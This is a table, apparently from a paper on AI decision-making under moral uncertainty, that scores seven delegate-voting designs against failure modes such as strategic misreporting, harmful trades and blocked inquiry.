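| Design | Dominated sequences | Harmful trades | Misreporting | Blocked inquiry | Weight inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote budgets (people and small AI agents) | Helps: delegates save votes for what matters most | Partly: a theory left out can save votes to stop a deal | Partly: overstating one stake leaves fewer votes for others | Little: a majority will spend heavily against a study | No: more credence still means more voting power |
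| Quotas on strong claims (proof only) | Helps: reports reveal each theory's priorities | Helps: coalitions gain little over many decisions | Helps: each exaggeration uses up a strong claim | No: a study affects later votes, so the decisions aren't independent | No: the quota takes credences as given |
| Perpetual voting (proofs and votes by trained models) | No: it counts wins and ignores stakes | Partly: losers gain weight for later votes | Partly: lying can still pay in later rounds | Partly: a minority eventually wins a vote, perhaps too late | Partly: small shifts matter less, but new theories start with full weight |
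| Keeping to a plan (proposal) | Partly: it covers only choices in the plan | No: harmful deals become more reliable too | No: the gains from a lie last longer | Mixed: delegates fear a study less, but the AI may ignore it | Mixed: later pressure has less effect, but earlier pressure lasts |
| Foreseeing later votes (small AI agents) | Partly: it avoids first steps that later votes would waste | Mixed: good and bad deals both collapse without enforcement | No: delegates see more ways to gain by lying | Worse: a majority acts before the study | No: it doesn't check where credences come from |
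| Limits, delays and review for credences (proposal) | No: these occur even when credences are fixed | No: delegates can still make the same trades | No: delegates can still lie about their rankings | Worse alone: a declining majority gets advance warning | Partly: they slow sudden pushes but can miss gradual ones |
| Higher bar for irreversible acts (proposal) | Little: reversible steps can still add up badly | Partly: two theories out of three can't do lasting harm alone | No: delegates may pretend an act is reversible | Partly: it stops the dam, but a majority can still reject a study | Partly: a brief, narrow majority can't make permanent changes |
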